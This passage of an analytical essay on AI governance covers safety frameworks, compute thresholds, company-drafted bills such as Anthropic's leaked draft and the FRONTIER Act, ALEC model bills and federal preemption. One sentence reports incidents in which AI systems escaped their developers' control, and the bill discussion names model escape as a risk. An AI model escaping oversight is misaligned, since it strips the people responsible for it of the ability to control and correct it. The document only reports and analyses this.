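When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it hoped the policy would inspire policymakers and other companies. The British government adopted the idea in autumn 2023 under the name "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the government's support and called on all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

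OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risk from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies chose different categories and thresholds, and each decided for itself whether a model had crossed its thresholds.

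### Seoul and Brussels

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It is unclear who drafted the text. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents it as guidance, while AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as a proposal from a private company.

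One passage repeats the eight White House promises almost word for word. What's new is that each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the promise applied to developers "unless they have already done so". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had largely done so already. The promise was a bigger step for most of the others, including Samsung, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

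The signatories also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had chosen them. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce these commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four developers had already agreed, at the previous summit, to open their systems to testing before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

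The European Union put safety frameworks under a regulator's supervision. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the AI Act at first covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and that the section on general-purpose models was added after ChatGPT's release. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show that they have done so. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code with comments from more than a thousand participants.

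The first commitment in the Code's safety chapter is to write a framework. Signatories must also give it to the EU's AI Office, a requirement that goes further than the Seoul text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that declines the Code still has to meet the Act's own duties, which carry fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

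### California's version

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended disclosure on the grounds that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then based SB 53 on the report. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

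The table compares Anthropic's first policy with the Seoul commitments and with SB 53 as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it shortly before the bill passed.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them, with outside input | Company sets and describes them |
| If precautions fall short | Pause training or delay release | Do not develop or release the model | No general duty to stop, but the company must follow its own framework |
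| Outside assessment | Expert testers try to elicit misuse at level 3 | Company explains who takes part, "if at all" | Company describes its use of third parties |
| Changes to the plan | Board approval | Public update with reasons | Yearly review; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 made safety frameworks enforceable but left their content to the companies. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that promises in its framework to halt training at a certain threshold now breaks the law if it continues, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" faces much less legal risk. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

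Some duties in the bill go beyond publishing a plan. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, even if they never release those models. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

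In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that these requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Three trade associations objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

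SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic described its 2023 policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols". The similar wording suggests a common origin, but SB 1047, which much of the industry fought, used the same phrase in 2024, and European data protection law has long required "technical and organisational measures". Even if California's drafters took the wording from Anthropic, that would not show that Anthropic urged them to.

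### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's law uses a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations to define which companies it covers, and that figure is older than the law. Anderljung and colleagues had already offered it as an example, estimating that this much computing would cost about $100 million or more. They called the threshold simple and objective, and noted that a developer could tell before training whether a model would cross it, but they made no definite recommendation.

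The figure of 10²⁶ operations came from a paper with many industry authors. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then used 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" as a threshold for reporting to the government. SB 1047, which much of the industry opposed, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 still uses the order's wording.

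Researchers often estimate training computation as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶. Doubling both the parameters and the data would raise the total to 2.4 × 10²⁶, and California's law would apply as well.

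In California, the developer's obligations then depend on its revenue. If it earned $400 million the year before, it would not need a safety framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but for each model it would only have to publish a short report listing such things as the release date, languages and intended uses. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

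The trade associations criticised this test on the grounds that small companies could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Acting on this objection would bring more developers under the law, but the associations' own members would also gain if smaller competitors had to bear the same costs.

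Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Anderljung and colleagues warned that better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the same computation, and suggested a formula to lower the threshold over time. California instead asks its Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. European regulators have more room to adjust because they can also consider a model's test results or whether at least 10,000 businesses use it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the AI Act, cites other research criticizing compute thresholds as easy to game. Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, later criticized the thresholds too and described how developers could get around one by splitting training across many machines.

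The word "frontier" also excludes some kinds of AI. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a system that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better. They also called frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies. If a legislature passes only that part, the law won't cover a hiring algorithm that discriminates against thousands of applicants.

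### Developers' proposals in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the largest developers were making competing proposals for what the law should require. OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, published that January, favoured developers working voluntarily with the federal government to test their models. In July, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish their frameworks, and suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million. California's final cutoff was five times as high, so the law covers fewer companies than Anthropic had suggested. If industry pressure explains the higher cutoff, it probably came from companies other than Anthropic.

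In late 2026 the debate turned to how to measure a model's capability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they took up a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

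For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and 1 is perfect, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards before going below it. Unlike a compute threshold, the limit would also apply to a model that improved through better algorithms.

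On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for instance, train a model on text that resembles the test. Kaplan also argued that using the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text.

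Kaplan was lead author on a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how prediction error falls as developers add computation. Anderljung and colleagues relied on that research and had already warned that prediction error was an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks. The choice of measure also affects competition, since a limit on perplexity, which measures prediction error, would constrain a company less if it made most of its progress through reinforcement learning. Neither company can settle the question alone, and the public disagreement gives legislators at least two positions to choose from.

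### Whether frameworks crowded out other options

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety work can steer governments away from binding rules. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks that programmers had designed to escape copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding existing law from changing future law, chiefly by lobbying. Yew and Judge think safety evaluations, and the frameworks that depend on them, can also change future law.

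Yew and Judge base their argument on two things companies say about evaluations. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes a voluntary promise based on those tests look sufficient. They also say the science of evaluation is very young, which makes a detailed law look premature and more research look like the sensible next step. That research then gives the tests more authority. Yew and Judge compare the process to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

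Yew and Judge quote a 2024 letter on SB 1047 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that judging the tests purely as safety measures can limit the remedies that policymakers consider, though they do not claim that the tests are useless.

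The letters show that companies made the argument, but not that it persuaded anyone. Newsom's main complaint in his veto message was that SB 1047 singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, though he also said that regulation should rest on evidence about AI's capabilities, which is close to Amodei's point. People can also believe the science is young without concluding that rules should be voluntary. Anderljung and colleagues called the standards for frontier models "nascent" and still discussed licensing.

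The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a related case in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. It points out that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with a federal institute in August 2024, whereas much of the industry fought SB 1047. This is the pattern one would expect if companies prefer voluntary cooperation to binding duties. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not fit the pattern, although that law mostly formalised what Anthropic already did and so placed little new burden on it.

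People outside the companies did much of the work on frameworks. METR came up with the idea, independent experts wrote the European Code, and academics and advocacy groups shaped SB 53. Yew and Judge are wary of such outside work because companies pay for some of it. They mention the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research on frontier risks with money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding may influence which questions researchers study, but it does not explain why the sponsors of SB 53 wanted independent audits in the bill.

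Turning a promise into law is also useful when companies might break it, and the lack of access to models before the Seoul summit suggests that they might. SB 53 gives the state a legal remedy against companies that break their promises, which the Seoul commitments did not. That remedy is weaker if a company can rewrite a difficult promise before breaking it, although the company would have to publish its reasons.

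Developers' staff had also helped put forward stronger or less familiar options. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Gillian Hadfield later contributed to the 2023 paper that discussed licences for developers. The first California law included neither licensed private regulators nor licences for developers, because other people rejected these ideas or never took them up.

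The debate over pausing AI development provides the clearest sign of one option displacing another. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were concrete and would stop development when tests showed it had become unsafe. Kingdon thought worked-out proposals had this advantage. Critics replied that people were defending an ideal version of these policies while companies adopted weaker ones. SB 53 partly supports this criticism, because it requires companies to have a framework but doesn't require the framework to include a pause.

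The law professor Gregory Dickinson has a different complaint. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already in the market, for much the same reason Stigler gave. He would instead rely on general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm, and let courts adapt it case by case. The option he sees as neglected is passing fewer new laws, which neither Anthropic's proposal nor SB 1047 offered.

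A rough comparison with Europe shows that the companies' template alone cannot explain why California's law is so much milder. The same companies had published the same frameworks in Europe, and the EU adopted their template, but it also put the companies under a regulator that can impose large fines and order a model off the market.

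## Bills drafted by companies

Anthropic's first safety framework took two years to become a legal duty, during which academics, civil servants and advocacy groups reworked the idea. A company can also influence law more directly by writing a bill itself. Members of Congress may introduce text from anyone, and no rule requires them to disclose who wrote it.

### Why lawmakers accept outside text

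*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about far more issues than they have time to work on. A member of the House of Representatives can employ at most 18 permanent staff to deal with everything from farm prices to foreign wars. A lobbyist who supplies research, a count of likely votes or a finished draft is donating labour, and it makes sense to donate it to legislators who share the lobbyist's goals. Political scientists had mainly explained lobbying as buying votes with campaign money or changing legislators' minds with information, and neither theory accounts for the time lobbyists spend with allies.

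In a simple version of their model, a legislator has *E* hours to divide between AI (*x*₁) and veterans' health care (*x*₂), so that *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *E*. A lobbyist then offers *s* hours of help that she can use only on AI. Her limit becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *E* + *s*, with *x*₂ still no greater than *E*. If *E* is 100 and she prefers to split her time evenly, each issue gets 50 hours. With 40 donated hours, each gets 70, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Work on AI rises by only 20 hours because she moves 20 of her own hours to veterans' health care.

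This version treats all work on AI as the same, but a draft bill reduces the work for only one form of a policy. Suppose a legislator wants a strict licensing bill that would take her staff 300 hours to write, but they have only 100. Adapting a company's milder draft would take 50, so she introduces that bill even though she still prefers the strict one. If an advocacy group gave her a strict draft that also needed only 50 hours of work, she would introduce that instead. A company's draft is therefore most likely to narrow the options when nobody else supplies one.

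Congress has its own drafting lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, but members have to tell them what a bill should do. State legislators often have less help, and many are part-time. They also have many AI bills to read. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), a guide from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), counts more than 1,000 introduced in 2025, up from about 130 in 2023.

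### What a draft does to later bargaining

Legislators can amend a bill drafted by a company, so drafting it does not give the company the power of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter. But people who want different provisions have to spend time changing the company's text.

Definitions are the hardest part of a bill to change because the rest depends on them. An amendment that lowers a compute threshold also changes which companies must hire auditors and report incidents. Each newly covered company then has a reason to object to the whole bill.

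A draft also determines what happens if officials do nothing. Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the government approves it. Under a law that requires the government to go to court to stop a release, the model stays available until the government wins. Both laws would let officials block a dangerous model, but delay, missing evidence and a shortage of staff hurt the developer under the first and the government under the second.

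The starting point also affects the outcome. If safety advocates open at 8 on the 0-to-10 scale of strictness and a company opens at 4, splitting the difference gives 6. If the company opens at 2, the result is 5. Real negotiations are less mechanical, and a company that opens very low can lose its allies.

Finally, a draft bill partly reveals what the company that wrote it would accept. When the developer best known for supporting regulation drafts a weak clause, opponents of regulation can argue that even this company asks for no more.

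### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which critics later used to judge Anthropic's draft bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity had motivated her to join him.

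The draft would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

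Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic's text might have looked ordinary in June, but by October it looked weak, and safety advocates were treating the FRONTIER Act as the stronger alternative. Hashim attributes the change to events over the summer, when AI systems escaped their developers' control in several incidents and employees of AI companies warned of disaster.

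### From Anthropic's framework to a bill

In June, Anthropic also published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for binding regulation. Amodei wrote in an accompanying essay that AI regulation should now go beyond transparency and resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory technical testing. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would keep state rules in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt "to set the terms" of a debate that was moving fast without the company, which was preparing to go public and fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court.

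The draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated is 37 pages long, has a header marking it privileged and confidential, and was last edited on 29 September. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished document with an empty findings section, penalties that are in brackets or blank, and three possible titles, including the AEGIS Act. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) says that *Politico* reported on the draft on 16 October and that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating it. The draft does not name Anthropic, so if a member of Congress had introduced it before then, colleagues could not have learned from the text where it came from.

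The table compares the main clauses with the FRONTIER Act or with state law, depending on which is the more useful comparison.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁵ operations | California: more than 10²⁶ | Stronger: covers more models |
| Revenue test | $500 million | California: $500 million | Same |
| Frequency of outside evaluation | Every 180 days | Illinois: yearly; Obernolte–Trahan draft of June: twice a year | Stronger than Illinois, about the same as the June draft |
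| Who may evaluate | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | FRONTIER: standards and licensing | Weaker |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | California: same figures | Same figures, used for a different purpose |
| Halting a model | Federal court decides, at Commerce's request | State frontier laws: no dedicated power | Adds a power, but closes other routes |
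| State laws | Overrides frontier safety rules and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | FRONTIER: overrides similar rules without that bar | Weaker: removes more state power |
| Later standards | Commerce cannot set any for evaluators or for safe models | FRONTIER: standards for evaluators | Weaker |
| Security, containment failure and automated AI research | Specific provisions | FRONTIER: less developed | Stronger |

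### Who the draft would cover

Anthropic's draft improves most clearly on California's law in its compute test. It would cover the hypothetical model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which SB 53 would not. Like California's law, the draft also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by doing part of the work after the first training run.

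A strict clause can still benefit the company that proposes it. Anthropic has well over $500 million in revenue and trains models far above either compute threshold, so the lower threshold would add little to its burden. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that some social media users suspected the company's regulatory strategy might hold back open-source competitors. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had raised a related worry that safeguards could burden smaller firms. The revenue test partly addresses this, because the main duties apply only to the largest developers. But a big technology company that gives away a mid-sized model would still have to comply.

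### Evaluators who register themselves

Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act call for outsiders to evaluate developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, which is more than California requires. Under Anthropic's version, the developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, as Stanciuc reported.

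The trouble is that lenient evaluators could qualify. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The clause on payment would stop a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Without common standards, that evaluator might not be breaking any rule. FRONTIER's licensing requirement is meant to address this, since a licensing body could exclude evaluators whose tests were too easy.

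Developers have reasons to want a choice of evaluator. Few organisations can test frontier models, and a slow licensing process might leave too few licensed evaluators to carry out checks every six months. This would be a reason to delay licensing or issue provisional licences, but it is a poor reason to rule out standards permanently.

### Halting a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft takes its 50-person and $1 billion figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to describe the risks a developer must plan for, and makes them a condition the government must meet before it can act. A threshold that suits a safety plan may be much too high for an emergency order, because officials usually have to act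 before they know how many people will be hurt.

Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington for the order and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. An order would initially last 45 days. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

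Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not instruct the court to consider the possible harm of leaving the model available. A judge would still hear about that harm, because Commerce would have to prove the risk, but the written instruction favours one side.

A simple comparison of expected costs favors suspending a model if *pH* > *C*, where *C* is the cost of the suspension, *p* is the probability of a disaster without it, and *H* is the cost of that disaster. If testers find a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, *pH* is $2 billion. Suspending the model for 45 days might cost its developer and customers $500 million, a quarter as much. Commerce could still lose the case, because a judge may not regard a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening as imminent.

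*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the court's role. Cimino compared that role to emergency procedures in occupational and chemical safety. He said that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody could ever use it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that those fields deal with ordinary dangers, whereas some AI disasters may be irreversible. He added that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down at once and argue in court afterwards.

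There is a good case for involving a court at some point. Officials had already shut down two Anthropic models, and LawAI sees a serious problem in officials being able to use legally doubtful powers against a developer without due process. Hashim and Mowshowitz accept that Anthropic had reason to fear the executive branch, but think it put its own protection ahead of the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. A right to a quick hearing after a shutdown would address much of Anthropic's concern while keeping the model unavailable in the meantime.

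Accounts of how the draft would affect the government's other powers are hard to reconcile. According to Stanciuc, it bars any agency or official besides Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace national security authorities or export controls. Whether the draft would make a model harder to stop than it is now, as Calvin claims, depends partly on which existing powers would remain.

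### State laws and later standards

The draft would have overridden the rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In his essay, Amodei lists all three as laws that Anthropic had supported. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also said preemption would help win votes, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit federal or state regulation. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner suggests that this pressure was real and did not begin with Anthropic. The company can fairly say that preemption was already part of the bargain in Congress when it wrote its proposal.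 It did less well at meeting its own condition, because the standard it offered in return was weaker in several respects than the one in FRONTIER.

The draft's most restrictive feature may be that it would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Because it would also have overridden state rules, only another act of Congress could have strengthened these parts of the law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". SB 53 is rigid too, but California can amend it every year, and other states can pass stricter laws.

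If Congress had enacted this clause together with the preemption, an official who wanted stricter tests in 2028 would have had no legal power to propose them as a rule. Researchers could have easily documented this narrowing of options without memos or interviews, but they would still have had to show that Congress adopted the clause because of Anthropic.

### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic's account of the document changed as criticism grew. A spokesperson first told *Politico* that the bill represented the Advanced AI Framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The following weekend, Cimino called it a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices that had wanted to see how the ideas would look as a bill. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

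Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold. He promised only further discussion of the court's role.

On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text. He said that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, which he described as short of a formal bill, and that it had made the preemption language too broad. Like Cimino, he said that congressional offices had asked for the text. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in the coming months.

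Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict a request from congressional offices, since the offices were already working on AI safety and wanted help they could not easily produce themselves. The offices asked for Anthropic's approach and Anthropic decided what that meant, so the request does not make the contents neutral. The account of the request also comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking like an invited adviser.

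Mowshowitz found it telling that Anthropic had offered such a text as a "template or anchor" as late as September, because a company usually expects to get less than it asks for. Amodei's explanation weakens this inference somewhat, because if he had not read the draft, it is a less reliable guide to what the company's leadership would have accepted. But legislative staff had this version, and they could have copied any clause without knowing whether he approved.

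No member of Congress had introduced the draft by early December. The leak's best-documented effect was on Anthropic, which changed its position on state powers within days. Critics could press for those changes because they had the exact wording, and a private briefing on the same ideas would have given them much less to work with. Leaks are a poor guide to how often companies circulate bills, because they miss the drafts that stay confidential. The main test of this draft's influence will be whether its less controversial clauses, such as those on security and automated AI research, appear in somebody else's bill.

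### State bills that OpenAI backed

OpenAI also tried to influence legislation in 2024 by supporting California's AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated images and other content, and opposing SB 1047. The state Senate never held a final vote on AB 3211. Legislators had developed the bill and other technology companies also supported it, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of who drafts laws.

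OpenAI may have influenced the text of California's SB 53. In August 2025, it wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of California's own incident reporting. Any legislator worried about duplicate paperwork could also have thought of this provision without OpenAI's request.

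In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have given the safety framework a new function, as part of a developer's defense against people seeking compensation. A legislature that adopted this approach would have ruled out strict liability for those harms as long as the law stood.

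Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Anthropic had supported. It requires yearly audits and contains no such shield. The two companies had backed bills that took different approaches, so legislators had more than one company's preferred approach to choose from.

OpenAI made its federal proposal in a policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A commentary with the same main title (Khan 2026) places the paper alongside the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which came out two days later. The published paper came too late to have shaped that 269-page draft, which its sponsors had negotiated for months. Private conversations could have had an effect earlier, but the public timetable gives no evidence that they did.

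The wider record in the states is harder to interpret. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies could have produced this pattern by writing the successful bills, supporting them or not fighting them. Legislators could also have produced it without any pressure, if they preferred rules that somebody had already tried.

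### ALEC and the Right to Compute Act

Unlike a company lobbying for its own text, ALEC is a membership organisation for state legislators that promotes limited government and free markets. Businesses can help fund it. Its communications and technology task force brings together legislators, private industry and policy experts, and Morabito says that task force members developed and vetted ALEC's AI model bills. The 2026 toolkit contains seven model policies that "any state legislator, business leader, or concerned citizen can pick up today".

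Industry therefore had a part in the process, but this does not show that frontier developers drafted the bills. Telephone companies, data centre owners and firms that merely use AI may also want fewer state rules. Workday, which sells human resources software and has circulated a model bill on AI in employment decisions, is not a frontier developer either. To attribute an ALEC bill to OpenAI or Google, a researcher would need evidence that the company proposed the text or worked on it.

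The model Right to Compute Act would require any state restriction on computing, including AI, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. American courts apply a very similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech. For ordinary economic regulation, they usually ask only whether the law is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. The Act would move many computing rules from this easier test to something close to strict scrutiny.

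If a state capped the computing power used to train a model, it could defend the cap under the ordinary test by saying that larger models may be more dangerous. The Right to Compute Act would require the state to show that the cap was necessary, and a developer could answer that safety tests or incident reports would achieve the same goal with less interference. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so some safety rules would survive, but licensing and caps would be harder to defend than disclosure requirements.

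Montana already has such a law, the Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. It sets essentially the same test as ALEC's for government restrictions on the use of computing resources. The test makes new duties harder to impose, though the law itself requires a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The close match with ALEC's text shows that the two are related, but not which influenced the other or whether any developer was involved in either.

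Montana's law does not remove options permanently, because an ordinary statute cannot bind a future legislature. Legislators could repeal it or write an exception into a later AI law. State agencies and local governments can do neither, and a developer could use the statute to challenge their rules in court.

ALEC is open about which options it wants legislators to reject. Its toolkit lists compulsory licences for developers of large language models, mandatory audits and a moratorium on research as examples of excessive control. Legislators who read it learn about these proposals and ALEC's reasons for opposing them, so in Bachrach and Baratz's terms this is open conflict over policy. A vote for a bill based on ALEC's model, which creates a general right to compute, would also make it harder for the state's agencies to impose measures that nobody there has yet proposed.

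## Moving the decision: preemption, moratoriums and ballot measures

Preemption by Congress is harder for states to escape than a state law such as Montana's Right to Compute Act, because no state can undo it and it blocks state measures not yet written. A company worried about licensing, audits and liability can oppose each one state by state, or ask Congress to take the decision away from the states.

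### What changes when Congress decides

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A moratorium without a federal standard sets only a ceiling. States have to stop regulating AI, and Congress requires nothing of developers, who answer only to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, and to their own promises. As the setter model predicts, legislators who dislike that situation will accept quite a weak federal proposal to end it.

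Moving the decision from the states to Congress also changes the odds that anyone acts. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 3 percent chance of passing a licensing law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. If only Congress may pass such a law, and its chance is also 3 percent, the overall chance is 3 percent. The real gap is smaller, because states copy one another and hear from the same lobbyists. But a law in one big state can be enough to affect the whole country, because developers usually sell the same model nationwide.

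Senate procedure is another obstacle to a federal safety standard. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Republicans put the 2025 moratorium in a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority could have stopped the states from regulating AI. A federal safety standard to replace the state rules would probably have needed 60 votes.

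### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

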